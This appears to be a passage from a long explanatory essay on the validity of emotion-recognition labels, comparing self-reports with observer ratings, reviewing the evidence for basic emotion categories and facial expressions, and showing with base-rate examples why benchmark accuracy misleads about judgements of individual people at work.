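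Shu and colleagues then took 213 posts for which the profiles differed and showed three emotion experts the model's word and the post author's word, without saying which was which. By majority vote, the experts preferred the model's word 97 times and the author's 89 times. They rated the two equally good five times and reached no majority in the other 22 cases. The experts disagreed with one another a good deal, with a kappa of 0.21.

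This shows that people who study emotion found the model's words plausible, but it doesn't establish that many of the model's errors were actually correct. The experts, like the model, were reading a stranger's post, so their preference is also an observer label. When they chose the model's word, they often explained that it was more specific or fitted the definition of an emotion better, but the post's author may have used a vaguer word because the feeling was vague. Authors also pick words in a hurry, and some might have accepted the model's suggestion if they had seen it.

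### Customers who say "thank you"

In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) tested emotion labels in customer service, a likely use of emotion recognition. They recruited 179 Dutch speakers, mostly in their early twenties, to play customers of airlines, online shops, travel agencies and telecoms companies. Each had 12 written chats with a student posing as a chatbot, who tried to steer each chat towards a good, neutral or bad mood. Afterwards, the participants labelled the emotions in their own messages from the first chat.

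Three annotators labelled the same 838 messages. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 among the annotators, but only 0.21 on average between an annotator and the participants.

Annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly about gratitude, with an alpha of 0.96, but their labels often differed from the participants' own. Among the messages that either an annotator or the participant had labelled as grateful, both had done so in only 28% of cases, and only the annotator had in 56%. People type "thank you" to end a conversation, and an annotator who takes the words at face value will label many of these messages as grateful. The opposite happened with fear and relief, which only the participant had reported in over 70% of cases.

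Part of the gap between 0.61 and 0.21 has causes other than misread feelings. The annotators had practice with the labels, while the participants had no training. Only the annotators chose "desire" in 91% of the cases where it was used, probably because customers who want their money back don't think of that as an emotion. The participants also labelled their first chat after finishing all twelve, which took about an hour and a half. Since they were playing customers, it isn't clear whether someone who ticked "anger" had been angry or was playing an angry customer.

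### The parts of an emotion

The comparisons so far treat self-reports as the correct answers, which is harder to defend once we ask what a self-report describes. A woman waiting to give a speech may have a pounding heart, want to leave the building and expect the audience to be hostile, yet sincerely say that she feels alert when someone asks how she is.

Psychologists usually say an emotional state includes the feeling itself, an appraisal (the person's judgement of what the situation means for them), changes in the body and an impulse to act. Some theories hold that these rise and fall together, but *Culture Moderates the Relationship Between Emotional Fit and Collective Aspects of Well-Being* describes the evidence for this as largely inconsistent. *Interoception and sexual response in women with low sexual desire* reports that in research on fear, the bodily, felt and behavioural responses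 often come at different times and are at least partly independent.

So "how afraid is she?" may have more than one correct answer. The woman knows best what she feels and what she expects of the audience. She can judge her heart rate only moderately well, and a colleague who sees her edging towards the door may know more than she does about her impulse to leave.

The MuSE result may arise because "activation" can mean either how stirred up someone feels or how animated they are, and listeners can only hear the second. A speaker who feels calm may talk fast and loudly out of habit. The speaker and the listener can then give different ratings without either being mistaken, but a system trained on listeners' labels still can't tell us how the speaker feels.

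### Where self-reports go wrong

Self-reports of feeling have well-known weaknesses, including errors of memory. People tend to overestimate both good and bad feelings when they look back, according to research cited in *Ecological Momentary Assessment versus Weekly Questionnaire Assessment of Change in Depression*. To avoid this, researchers can have people rate their feelings in the moment, for example by prompting them on their phones several times a day.

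*Tinnitus Measured in Everyday Life* describes a study by Ben-Zeev and Young that compared symptom ratings made at the time with ratings made in retrospect. Hospital patients with depression rated 7 of 13 symptoms as more severe in retrospect than they had at the time, and the other six about the same. People without depression remembered some symptoms as more severe and others as less severe. The distortion isn't always large. *Recall bias affects pain and depression assessment in multimorbidity*, a pilot study of 18 older adults, reports that remembered symptoms were on average about a fifth of a standard deviation worse than the momentary ratings.

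People may also forget an experience altogether, or decide not to mention it again. *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss* describes 48 adolescents who had reported suicidal thoughts in momentary ratings. In a later survey, 20 of them said they had had none during that period. These are thoughts rather than emotions, but a dataset that relied on the later answers would have been wrong about those 20.

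A prompt for a momentary rating interrupts whatever the person was doing and may change the mood they are asked to rate. Someone in a gloomy mood may also judge the present moment too harshly, and asking sooner doesn't prevent this.

People also hold things back. In the study by Bagdon and colleagues, people often left out negative emotions when they posted about an event, and rarely added emotions they hadn't felt. They have less reason to do this in a confidential questionnaire than in a public post. But a company that asks its employees whether they feel stressed, and knows who gave which answer, should expect them to hold back a good deal.

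People also use rating scales differently, so two people who feel equally good may give themselves a 5 and a 7. Suppose observers perceived everyone's feelings perfectly, but each speaker added a personal amount to their ratings, and these amounts varied as much from speaker to speaker as the feelings themselves. The CCC between observers and speakers would be only 0.67. These differences can therefore make observers look less accurate than they are. They are unlikely to explain the 0.03 for activation in MuSE, because by the same calculation the added amounts would have to vary about eight times as much as the feelings.

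Some people have trouble identifying and describing their own emotions, a difficulty psychologists call alexithymia. Someone with alexithymia may report a tight stomach and bad sleep where a friend would see anxiety, so an attentive observer could be the better source. But researchers usually measure alexithymia with questionnaires that ask people how well they know their own feelings, and answering them requires some of the insight that may be missing.

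### A sincere denial

Suppose a man learns that a colleague got the promotion he wanted. At dinner he gives one-word answers and puts the plates down hard. His wife and two children all think he is angry. He considers it honestly and says he isn't.

Philosophers call the special weight of his answer first-person authority. Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, describes it roughly as being owed deference when you say what mental state you are in. The case for deference here is that he can notice whether there is any anger behind the way he is handling the plates, while his family can only see how he handles them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* lists several views of what makes such knowledge special. One view is that it is more secure than other knowledge. Another is that a person's statements about their own mind are presumed true, which leaves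 open how they came to know.

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that people deserve much less trust, because we make gross errors about our own current experience, including emotional experience, even when we reflect at length in good conditions. Some of his questions are very general, such as whether all joy shares a distinctive feel. A person could get that question wrong and still know that she is joyful. But if people can be badly wrong about what an emotion is like even after careful reflection, it would be surprising if they were never wrong about whether they have one.

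Other people can also cause you to misjudge your own feelings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a friend, to hide her own anger, accuses you of being angry, and you believe her because she is usually reliable. Defenders of introspection can reply that the error came from trusting her, not from introspection. The example still matters for evaluation, because if the man at dinner gives in and says "I suppose I am angry", he may have discovered something, or his family may have talked him into it. An app that displays "You seem angry" and then asks the user to confirm will collect self-reports that are partly copies of its own output.

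The family and the man could disagree for several reasons. He may only be tired, in which case they have misread him. Software makes this kind of mistake too. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) compared descriptions of people working alongside a robot. A system that combined a face classifier with an object detector gave more negative descriptions than human observers, who often saw concentration or contentment. The man may also be tense and want to bang things without feeling angry, in which case his family have read his behaviour correctly but he is right about the feeling. Or he may have a feeling that they would call anger and he calls disappointment. He is plainly wrong about how he feels only if he feels angry and hasn't noticed.

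Later events can help distinguish these possibilities. If he is cheerful after a nap, he was probably tired. If he tells a friend the next day, without prompting, that he had been furious, his denial looks much less believable. It seems reasonable to believe him unless enough independent evidence contradicts him. Three relatives who agree aren't three independent pieces of evidence, because they all saw the same incident with the plates.

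If observers label a man angry but he doesn't report anger, a system that also calls him angry would be marked wrong on a dataset that uses self-reports. That may be unfair, but the developer can't count the answer as correct just because observers agreed with the system. If observer labels could overrule self-reports whenever the two conflicted, comparing them would no longer test anything.

### Using several imperfect measures

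A standard can be wrong in particular cases and still be the best one available. People came to trust early thermometers partly because the readings rose when things felt hotter. Felt warmth was a poor standard, but they had no better one to start with. Later, they could use thermometers to show that people misjudge the temperature of lukewarm water if their hand has just been in snow.

Bodily measurements also depend on self-reports. A racing heart can accompany fear, excitement or climbing stairs, and researchers learn which bodily changes go with fear largely by asking people whether they are afraid. No instrument yet measures emotions well enough to replace these reports the way thermometers replaced reports of warmth.

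Asking the person more than once is the simplest improvement. If two ratings of the same state correlate at 0.5, the average of four such ratings would correlate at 0.8 with the average of another four. Averaging reduces only random error, so it would not correct the ratings of someone who always hides their sadness.

To deal with errors that repeat themselves, researchers need measures that go wrong for different reasons. Suppose they have self-reports, observers' ratings and a bodily measure for the same moments, and assume that all three reflect one underlying state and that their errors are unrelated. They can then estimate how closely each measure follows the state, although nobody has observed the state directly. For self-reports, the estimated correlation with the state is

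√(r₁ × r₂ / r₃)

Here r₁ is the correlation between self-reports and observers' ratings, r₂ is that between self-reports and the bodily measure, and r₃ is that between observers' ratings and the bodily measure. With invented values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the result for self-reports is √(0.09 / 0.2), or about 0.67. The same calculation gives about 0.45 for both the observers' ratings and the bodily measure. So even when observers' ratings and self-reports correlate at only 0.3, the self-reports can be fairly good and the observers can be more accurate than that correlation alone would indicate.

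The formula's assumptions are hard to meet. If a speaker hides distress both in their expression and in the questionnaire, the self-reports and the observers' ratings share an error, and the formula will overestimate the accuracy of both. It also assumes that all three measures track the same state. If the man at dinner has the tense body and bad temper of anger but not the feeling, then his answer, his family's opinion and his heart rate measure different things. Averaging them would give moderate anger, which describes none of them, so it would be better to record all three separately.

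## Whether the basic emotion categories are valid targets

Even if a man and his family agree that he is angry, labelling his state "anger" assumes that anger is one kind of state, which different people share and which differs from disgust, disappointment and tiredness. Most datasets use labels for about six such states, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether emotions divide up this way.

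### Where the six came from

In 1872, Darwin matched certain facial expressions to certain emotions, using a neurologist's photographs and an anatomist's drawings. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) says he stipulated these matches rather than discovering them. Paul Ekman's team later looked for evidence that they held worldwide.

In his best-known fieldwork, Ekman read short stories to the Fore of highland Papua New Guinea, such as one in which the listener's child had died, and asked them to show how their face would look. Then 34 American students watched videos of nine of the Fore and picked one of six emotion words for each pose. They picked the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust, but only 27% for surprise and 18% for fear, where guessing would give 17%. The review *Cultural differences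 in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes the Americans' accuracy as high, which is fair for happiness and sadness but not for fear.

Choosing from a list of words also makes people more likely to agree. If happiness is the only pleasant option, anyone who thinks a smile looks proud or relieved will still pick happiness. Barrett and colleagues call agreement of 20–39% weak, 40–69% moderate and 70% or more strong. In the studies they reviewed, people in industrialised countries reached moderate to strong agreement with the expected word when they chose from a list, but only weak to moderate agreement when they thought of a word themselves.

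The predictions were less accurate in remote societies. Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua New Guinea, looked at photographs Ekman had taken of the Fore going about their day. Their answers matched his labels no more often than chance, whether or not they had a list of emotions to choose from. In another study, they saw the wide-eyed, gasping face that is supposed to show fear as threatening.

In 1978 Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a catalogue of the visible movements a face can make. Each "action unit" corresponds roughly to one muscle or group of muscles. Unit 4 lowers the brows, unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the mouth. Trained coders record which units are active without judging what the person feels, so researchers can use FACS to check whether angry people scowl.

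The idea that particular facial movements express particular emotions is a separate hypothesis. It holds, for example, that units 6 and 12 together (a Duchenne smile) express happiness, and that units 4, 5, 7 and 23 (lowered brows, raised upper lids, tightened lids and tightened lips) express anger.

### What basic emotion theory claims

According to the original form of basic emotion theory, each of a few emotions has its own inherited programme, which sets off a characteristic feeling, bodily reaction and facial expression. Ekman wrote in 1980 that people who feel an emotion and aren't trying to disguise it make the same face wherever they come from. When people feeling the same emotion make different faces, proponents of the theory often attribute the difference to "display rules", the customs about which feelings to show.

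The psychologist James Russell objects that display rules can make basic emotion theory impossible to refute. In Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues' *Debate* (2015), an exchange between theorists, he discusses an experiment in which Americans and Japanese watched a disgusting film. Their faces moved similarly when they were alone but differently in company, and Ekman attributed the difference to display rules. But nobody had said beforehand what the rule was, or shown that the Japanese followed it and the Americans didn't, so the only evidence for the rule was that the predicted face was missing.

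In the same exchange, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro defend a revised theory that covers about 20 emotions and no longer requires each to have its own facial expression. People show pride, for instance, with a smile, a raised head and an expanded posture, and they can convey gratitude with a brief touch but not with the face or voice. Keltner and Monroy (2026) have since applied this approach to awe in *The expression of awe*, which describes a pattern of mouth and gaze movements, vocal bursts and an upward tilt of the head.

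Keltner and Cordaro also concede that even for the original six emotions, facial movements correlate only weakly with reported feelings, at about 0.25 to 0.40. The current version of the theory therefore gives little support to programs that take their categories from it and judge emotion from a single photograph of a face.

### Other explanations of a frightened face

Russell imagines a woman called Sally who meets a bear. She judges it dangerous, her heart races, she looks for an escape route, she feels afraid and her eyes widen. Original basic emotion theory would attribute all of these responses to a fear programme. Rival theories explain her facial expression differently, and each suggests a different label for a photograph of her.

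Appraisal theorists such as Klaus Scherer think that individual judgements produce individual parts of the expression. Sally's brows may rise because the bear is unexpected, and someone who opens the door to a surprise party may raise theirs for the same reason. A label based on this theory would record her judgements, such as "unexpected", "dangerous" and "hard to escape".

Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli, who defend the behavioural ecology view, see facial expressions as tools for influencing other people. Fridlund explains a threat face as a signal that someone may attack if the other person doesn't back down. Sally's expression might similarly get a companion to stop walking. On this view, a label would describe what she is likely to do next or what she wants from others, and Fridlund sees no need to mention emotion.

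Two studies of winning judo fighters support the idea that an audience affects whether people smile. In one study, only 8 of 55 winners made a Duchenne smile, all of them while interacting with someone. In the other, 25 of 119 winners made one. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion holds that the brain interprets bodily sensations using concepts learned from experience and culture. When Sally meets a bear in the woods, her pounding heart becomes part of fear, but on a roller coaster it might become part of excitement. On this view, the word "fear" covers varied episodes that share no single facial expression, and a photograph of Sally without the bear leaves out much of what makes this episode fear.

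Alan Cowen and Keltner agree that faces carry information about specific emotions but think that six categories are far too few. They describe more than 20 kinds of emotion that blend into one another, so Sally's label might be a profile with a lot of fear and a little awe.

### How often the predicted face appears

Researchers can test the original theory by making people feel an emotion and recording their faces. In *Coherence between emotion and facial expression*, Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013) reviewed laboratory experiments of this kind and found large differences between emotions.

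| Emotion | What the participants experienced | How many showed the predicted face |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | A clowning experimenter | 100% made a Duchenne smile |
| Amusement | A joke | 57% smiled, 23% with a Duchenne smile |
| Disgust | A scene in a horror film | 36% wrinkled their nose, none raised their upper lip |
| Surprise | Various unexpected events | 0–8% made the full face |
| Fear | A frightening film | None made the full face, 18% made part of it |
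| Anger | Another child cheating at a game | 4% |

Reisenzein and colleagues conclude that the mismatch can't be explained by the experiments being too mild or by people hiding their feelings. In one experiment, people left the laboratory and found themselves in a strange new room, yet each part of the surprise face appeared in only 21–33% of them.

Durán and Fernández-Dols pooled studies of all six emotions in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). On average, people showed the full predicted expression about 13% of the time when they felt an emotion, or 23% counting partial expressions. The average correlation between how intensely people reported feeling an emotion and how intensely their faces showed it was 0.30. An earlier version of the analysis, which Barrett and colleagues cite, covered 76 studies and 4,487 people and had similar results.

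Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial expressions. Witkower, Rule and Tracy replied in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), pointing out that the association between emotion and expression is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in social and personality psychology. They also argue that it would have been larger if the main analyses had included studies that follow the same person over time and had counted amusement as happiness.

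Both sides can be right because they mean different things by "reliably". Witkower and colleagues mean that the association is real and large by the standards of their field, where the average correlation is about 0.2. Durán and Fernández-Dols mean that a person who feels the emotion can be expected to make the matching facial expression, which isn't true if the full expression is absent 87% of the time.

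Anyone who wants to diagnose a state needs to know how far a face narrows down the possibilities. With a correlation of r, the typical error of the best straight-line prediction, as a share of the error from giving everyone the average, is

√(1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.30, someone who estimates the intensity of people's anger from their faces would make errors only about 5% smaller than someone who never looks at them. Measurement error makes the true link look weaker than it is, but even a correlation of 0.50 would reduce errors by only 13%.

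The objection about excluded studies is strong for amusement. In the experiments Reisenzein and colleagues reviewed, the correlation between a person's amusement and their smiling from one moment to the next averaged between 0.56 and 0.73. At 0.70, observing the person's smiling reduces the error in estimating their amusement by 29%. But the few comparable results for fear and anger were below 0.20, though those studies measured single muscles while people imagined scenes. A system may therefore be fairly good at detecting from someone's face that they find a joke funny, but poor at detecting that they are afraid.

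Witkower and colleagues' reading is enough to refute the claim that faces have nothing to do with feelings. Durán and Fernández-Dols's reading matters more for diagnosing an emotion from a face, but their 13% is the share of people with an emotion who make the predicted face, whereas a user wants to know what share of people making that face have the emotion. That share also depends on how common the emotion is and how often people make the face without it, and most studies don't report the latter.

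### What scowling actors were portraying

A scowl is good evidence of anger only if people rarely scowl for other reasons. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, using 604 photographs from two books by Howard Schatz. Schatz had given well-known actors detailed scenarios without emotion words, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. Volunteers read each scenario without seeing the photograph and rated how strongly it evoked each of 13 emotions. Three experts coded the actors' facial movements with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS).

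The researchers compared each pose with the face that basic emotion theory predicts:

Match = 2 × shared action units / (units in the pose + units in the prediction)

If the prediction for anger is units 4, 5, 7 and 23, and an actor uses 4, 7 and 25 (parted lips), the prediction and the actor's expression share two units and the match is 4/7, or 0.57. The typical match for an emotion averaged 0.32 across the 13 emotions. Fear, happiness and surprise scored between 0.44 and 0.50. Awe had the highest match, 0.63, but only two scenarios fell into that category.

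Actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios, and about half of all their scowls occurred in scenarios that evoked something other than anger. In this collection, a program that labelled every scowl as anger would miss most of the anger scenarios, and about half of its anger labels would be wrong.

The actors weren't necessarily feeling anything, and a photographer making a book may prefer unusual faces to typical ones. The study is therefore limited evidence about spontaneous expressions, but it does cast doubt on datasets of posed emotions. Actors given a story seem to produce much more varied faces than people given the word "anger", so a test made of faces posed from a single word is easier. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) similarly notes that face classifiers can reach 96.8% accuracy, but that developers train them on extreme expressions, which are rare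 in everyday life.

### More categories and newer software

Cowen and Keltner could say that the six categories failed because they were the wrong ones. In 2021, Cowen's group used a neural network to analyse millions of online videos and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar contexts around the world, though nobody had asked the people in the videos how they felt.

In a later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), the same group did ask viewers how they felt. They recorded 45,231 reactions to 2,185 short videos, mostly from people in North America, Europe and Japan. Viewers described their feelings about each video by choosing from 34 emotions. The researchers found 21 distinct kinds of experience that English-language and Japanese answers had in common, at least 12 of which could be predicted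 from viewers' faces.

Predictions were more accurate when they used more people's faces. Using everyone's reactions to a video, the researchers predicted the average experience with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, after adjusting for sampling error. With one person's reaction, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.14. Even the single-person figures do not measure how well someone's face predicts their own feelings, because the researchers compared each prediction with other viewers' reports.

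The study's instructions told viewers to use their faces expressively, so that others could understand their feelings. This was a reasonable way to find out which expressions people can make, but it probably made their faces more informative than they would be if they watched the same videos alone at home. The results are therefore good evidence that six categories leave a lot out, but much weaker evidence that a longer list lets software identify what an individual feels when that person isn't trying to communicate.

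Recent work with the original categories is mixed. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* reports some of the strongest results for software. In one of its two groups, FaceReader's scores correlated with self-reports at 0.87 for happiness, 0.60 for anger and 0.55 for sadness. The confidence interval for sadness runs from 0.25 to 0.75, so the true correlation could be modest or strong.

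*Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* describes conversations meant to make one speaker feel angry, sad or joyful. The speakers reported the intended feelings, but the anger and sadness measured in their faces did not differ significantly between conditions. Their faces showed about as much joy in the angry conversations as in the joyful ones, and less in the sad ones. People often smile at whoever they are talking to, as the behavioural ecology view would predict.

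### Why accuracy can't validate its own categories

Ancient physicians divided people into four temperaments (choleric, melancholic, sanguine and phlegmatic) and attributed each to an excess of a bodily fluid, such as yellow bile in choleric people. Suppose a laboratory asks actors to pose as each type, keeps the photographs that judges agree on and trains a neural network on them. The choleric actors scowl, the melancholic ones stare at the floor, and the network matches 98% of the labels on photographs of new actors. This accuracy would not be evidence that yellow bile makes people choleric.

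A high score on new photographs would still show that the labels follow a visible pattern. If the labels were random, the network could memorise the training photographs but would do no better than chance on new ones. Here the pattern is a shared idea of what a choleric person looks like, and a network can learn it whether or not choleric people exist.

In an article from Northeastern University, *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements–and neither can AI*, Barrett argues that companies claiming to detect anger probably have algorithms that detect scowling, at least in good conditions. If every photograph labelled "anger" in a dataset of posed emotions shows a scowl, we can't tell from a system's accuracy whether it detects anger or only scowling.

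We also cannot use accuracy to choose the number of categories. In the invented confusion matrix for happiness, fear and surprise, the system matched 82 of 100 labels, and its most common mistake was labelling fear as surprise. If we merge fear and surprise into one category, the same answers match 95 labels. If we merge all three emotions, they match 100. The score rises each time, although the system has learned nothing and its answers have become less informative.

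### Testing the categories on something else

A defender of the six categories can reply that we should test them on outcomes that played no part in the labelling. Suppose a company runs software on its customer calls and finds that the callers it marks as angry are three times as likely as other callers to cancel within a month. That would be evidence that "anger" corresponds to something real. Doctors come to trust a diagnosis in the same way, by checking whether it predicts how an illness develops and which treatment helps.

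This is a good reply, but the temperament network might pass the same test. The people it calls choleric are scowling, and scowling customers may well cancel more often. A successful prediction shows that the system has detected a useful signal. To support anger as a category, anger labels would also have to predict the outcome better than other descriptions of the same recordings, such as a list of facial movements or a rating of how unpleasant the caller's feelings are.

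The case for an emotion category is stronger if it predicts several different things. Knowing that a person is angry should help predict what they will do, what is happening in their body and what would calm them down. A category that predicts only whether customers cancel may just be another name for dissatisfaction with the company.

Barrett and colleagues report that summaries of hundreds of experiments have found no set of bodily changes that reliably accompanies one emotion and not others. Skin conductance, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same during anger. Some brain-imaging studies have distinguished emotions by patterns of activity, but the patterns differ from study to study. A consistent pattern may still exist that current instruments are too crude to detect.

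*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) found that the software did not detect from people's faces when they felt unsafe. This doesn't show that fear is an invalid category. People may feel unsafe without moving their faces much, or the software may have missed their facial movements.

The best evidence for specific categories comes from Cowen and colleagues, who tested whether videos that evoked a given feeling in English-language viewers also evoked it in Japanese viewers. After adjustment for differences within each group, the correlations exceeded 0.9 for amusement, fear and sadness, compared with 0.74 for valence and about −0.07 for activation. If specific emotions were just combinations of valence and activation, they would be unlikely to carry over so much better than either. These results support the categories people use to describe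 their own experience, including many outside the six basic emotions, but not the idea that each emotion has its own facial expression.

### What other kinds of label repair

Ratings of valence and activation don't require every state to fit one of six categories, and they can distinguish slight annoyance from fury. But fear and anger are both unpleasant and usually agitated, so the two ratings may not separate a customer who wants to shout from one who wants to leave. Activation is also hard to measure. It failed to carry over into Japanese, and FaceReader's activation scores had no significant correlation with self-reports in either of the groups where its valence scores did.

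Longer lists cover states that the six leave out, so a system no longer has to call a confused or embarrassed person neutral. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, had 5,833 people in six countries imitate faces from photographs and rate what the expressions meant, using 48 terms in their own language. A neural network found 28 distinct dimensions in the answers. This shows that people find many more than six meanings in faces, but the people in the original photographs may have felt something other than what the participants saw.

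A longer list, even one of 27 emotions, also keeps the assumption that an emotion belongs to one person. *The relational ground of emotion* criticises this assumption in emotion theories, starting from the African philosophy of Ubuntu, which treats people as formed by their relationships. Some states, such as collective enthusiasm, may belong to a group. Labelling each face separately in a jubilant football crowd might miss what the people are doing together.

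Free descriptions are the most flexible because they can capture mixed feelings and the reasons for a feeling. No single label could convey "relieved that it's over but embarrassed about how it went", for example. They can also describe emotions that have no common English name, such as *gigil*, a Filipino word for the urge to squeeze something cute.

The description is difficult to score. If the evaluator uses a dictionary to translate it into "happiness", most of the detail is lost and the system is again scored on the old categories. If people or another model judge whether the description fits, the score depends on their impression of the person. The best judge would usually be the person described, who could say that "relieved" was right but that the embarrassment was about something else.

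## From an average score to a judgement about one person

If every label in a dataset were an honest and accurate self-report, and anger were one kind of state that everyone shares, a system that scored well on it would have learned how angry people tend to look. But a manager who sees "angry" next to an employee's name wants to know how likely this employee is to be angry now, and an average score doesn't give that probability.

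### The same scowl in two places

The answer depends partly on how common anger is. In this invented example, people scowl in 30% of angry moments and 5% of all other moments. They are angry in half the moments in the test set, but only 5% of the time at work.

| Out of 10,000 moments | In the test set | At work |
|---|---|---|
| Angry moments | 5,000 | 500 |
| Scowls in angry moments | 1,500 | 150 |
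| Other moments | 5,000 | 9,500 |
| Scowls in other moments | 250 | 475 |
| Share of scowls that mean anger | 86% | 24% |

People scowl for the same reasons in both columns. But at work there are 19 times as many moments without anger as with it, so even if people only occasionally scowl in concentration, those scowls outnumber the angry ones.

The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a state once a sign of it has appeared:

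P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) / P(scowl)

The vertical bar means "given", and P(scowl) is the share of all moments in which the person scowls, angry or not. At work, P(scowl) is 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0625, so the probability that the person is angry, given a scowl, is 0.015 / 0.0625 = 0.24.

The rule is easier to use with odds. A scowl is six times as common in angry moments as in others, so seeing one multiplies the odds of anger by six. The odds rise from 1:1 to 6:1 in the test, and from 1:19 to 6:19 at work. For a scowl at work to make anger as likely as it is after a scowl in the test, people would have to scowl in only about one in 380 of the moments when they aren't angry.

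Accuracy can rise even as a program's "angry" answers become less reliable. A program that answers "angry" whenever it detects a scowl, and "not angry" otherwise, is right 62.5% of the time in the test and 92% of the time at work, but three out of four of its "angry" answers at work are wrong. A program that never answered "angry" would be right 95% of the time at work.

Real datasets can differ even more. Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, used a set of 467 posed videos and a set of 470 spontaneous ones, which showed students reacting to film and television scenes. Anger is the label for 78 of the posed videos but only 3 of the spontaneous ones. With the invented scowling rates, a scowl would mean anger 55% of the time in the posed set and 4% in the spontaneous set.

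A developer who knows how common anger is in a workplace can correct for this. But the correction uses the workplace average, and people differ in how often they get angry. A scowl means anger 6% of the time for someone who is angry 1% of the time, and 60% of the time for someone who is angry 20% of the time, even if the two people scowl equally often when angry and equally often when not.

### Differences between people and changes within one

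In another invented example, three receptionists rate their happiness from 1 to 10 on a quiet day and a busy day, while a camera counts their smiles per hour.

| | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 smiles, happiness 4 | 6 smiles, happiness 3 |
| Ben | 10 smiles, happiness 6 | 14 smiles, happiness 5 |
| Carla | 18 smiles, happiness 8 | 22 smiles, happiness 7 |

Across all six days, smiles and happiness have a correlation of 0.83, because the receptionists who smile more are generally happier. But all three smile more on the busy day, when they have more visitors to greet, even though they are less happy. A system that estimated happiness from smiles would get the direction of every change wrong, even though its estimates correlated at 0.83 with the self-reports.

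Some people smile a lot whatever their mood, so smiles are a poor way to compare their amusement with other people's. But each of them may still smile more than usual when amused. In the experiments Reisenzein and colleagues reviewed, a person's smiling followed their amusement from moment to moment quite closely. A test with one clip per person can't detect this pattern because it doesn't show how each person's smiling changes with their amusement.

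An average can also hide the people a system always gets wrong. A system that is right 97% of the time about everybody has about the same average accuracy as one that is right 99% of the time about 98 people and never right about two others. When the first system is wrong about someone, its next answer about them is usually right, but the second is wrong about the same two people every time, and their manager can't tell from the score who they are.

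Checking again can even make the judgement worse. Suppose a woman's relaxed face looks like a scowl, and her manager sees three alerts in a week. All three scowls have the same cause, the shape of her face, so the second and third add no evidence that she is angry. But the manager may feel almost certain that she is, because three independent signs of anger would multiply the odds by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 and raise the probability from 5% to 92%.

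Edward Kang, who studies speech emotion recognition at New York University, argues in NYU Steinhardt's *Alexa, Am I Happy?* that these systems exclude people, such as autistic people, who may express emotion in ways the systems can't interpret. Training on actors' stereotyped performances is a reason to expect errors, but it doesn't show how common they are. Autistic people also differ a good deal from one another.

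Researchers have measured some differences between groups. Models often mistake fear for surprise in children's faces, and in Cowen and colleagues' study, one viewer's face predicted other viewers' reports less well in Japan than in the United States.

### Anger behind a pleasant voice

Kang has also studied call centres where software rates whether operators sound pleasant enough, and good ratings can earn them a bonus. An operator whom a caller has been insulting for ten minutes might sound pleasant even though she is furious and would say so in a confidential questionnaire.

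Suppose an office worker is furious but sounds pleasant. "Pleasant" describes her voice correctly, but not her mood. If she sounds exactly the same when she is content, her tone is no evidence of whether she is angry, and no amount of training will enable a system to tell from her voice. If she sounds too sweet when she is angry, the extra sweetness is a sign of anger in her, although it may be a sign of a good mood in most of her colleagues. Someone at the next desk might know this about her, but a system trained on the whole office would probably mistake the sweetness for happiness.

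The caller's insults are better evidence. A system that heard both sides of the call could infer that the operator is probably angry, since most people would be. But it would infer the same about an operator who finds such callers funny, unless it knew how that operator usually reacts.

Masking is likely to be most common where employers pay for a pleasant voice. Stark and Hoey (2019) argue in *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems* that models meant to describe people's emotions also push people to conform to a partial and artificial measure. Operators who know which tone earns the bonus have a reason to use it whatever their mood. Their tone then becomes worse evidence of how they feel, so using the system could make it less accurate than it was when the company tested it.

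### When the recordings change

The workplace calculation assumed that people scowl at the same rates at work as in the test, but they may not. Spontaneous expressions also look different from posed ones. In a 2020 comparison, Dupré and colleagues ran eight commercial programs, including one from Microsoft and an earlier version of FaceReader, on videos of both kinds. The programs matched between 48% and 62% of the labels overall, while 14 human observers averaged 72%. The two best programs came close to the observers on posed expressions, but most of the eight did worse on spontaneous ones.

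The change from posed to spontaneous faces may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets also contain different proportions of each emotion, and the labels for the spontaneous videos were only the impressions of the people who compiled them. Dupré and colleagues cite a clearer comparison, from an earlier study of a program called CERT. CERT recognised 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones. People's accuracy fell only from 88% to 79%, so the subtle faces contained information that the software wasn't using.

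*Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* reports recognition rates from 34% to 83%, depending on the database. More intense expressions were easier to recognise. People and software made similar mistakes, so a low score can reflect difficult recordings rather than bad software, and a buyer can't interpret a score without knowing which recordings produced it.

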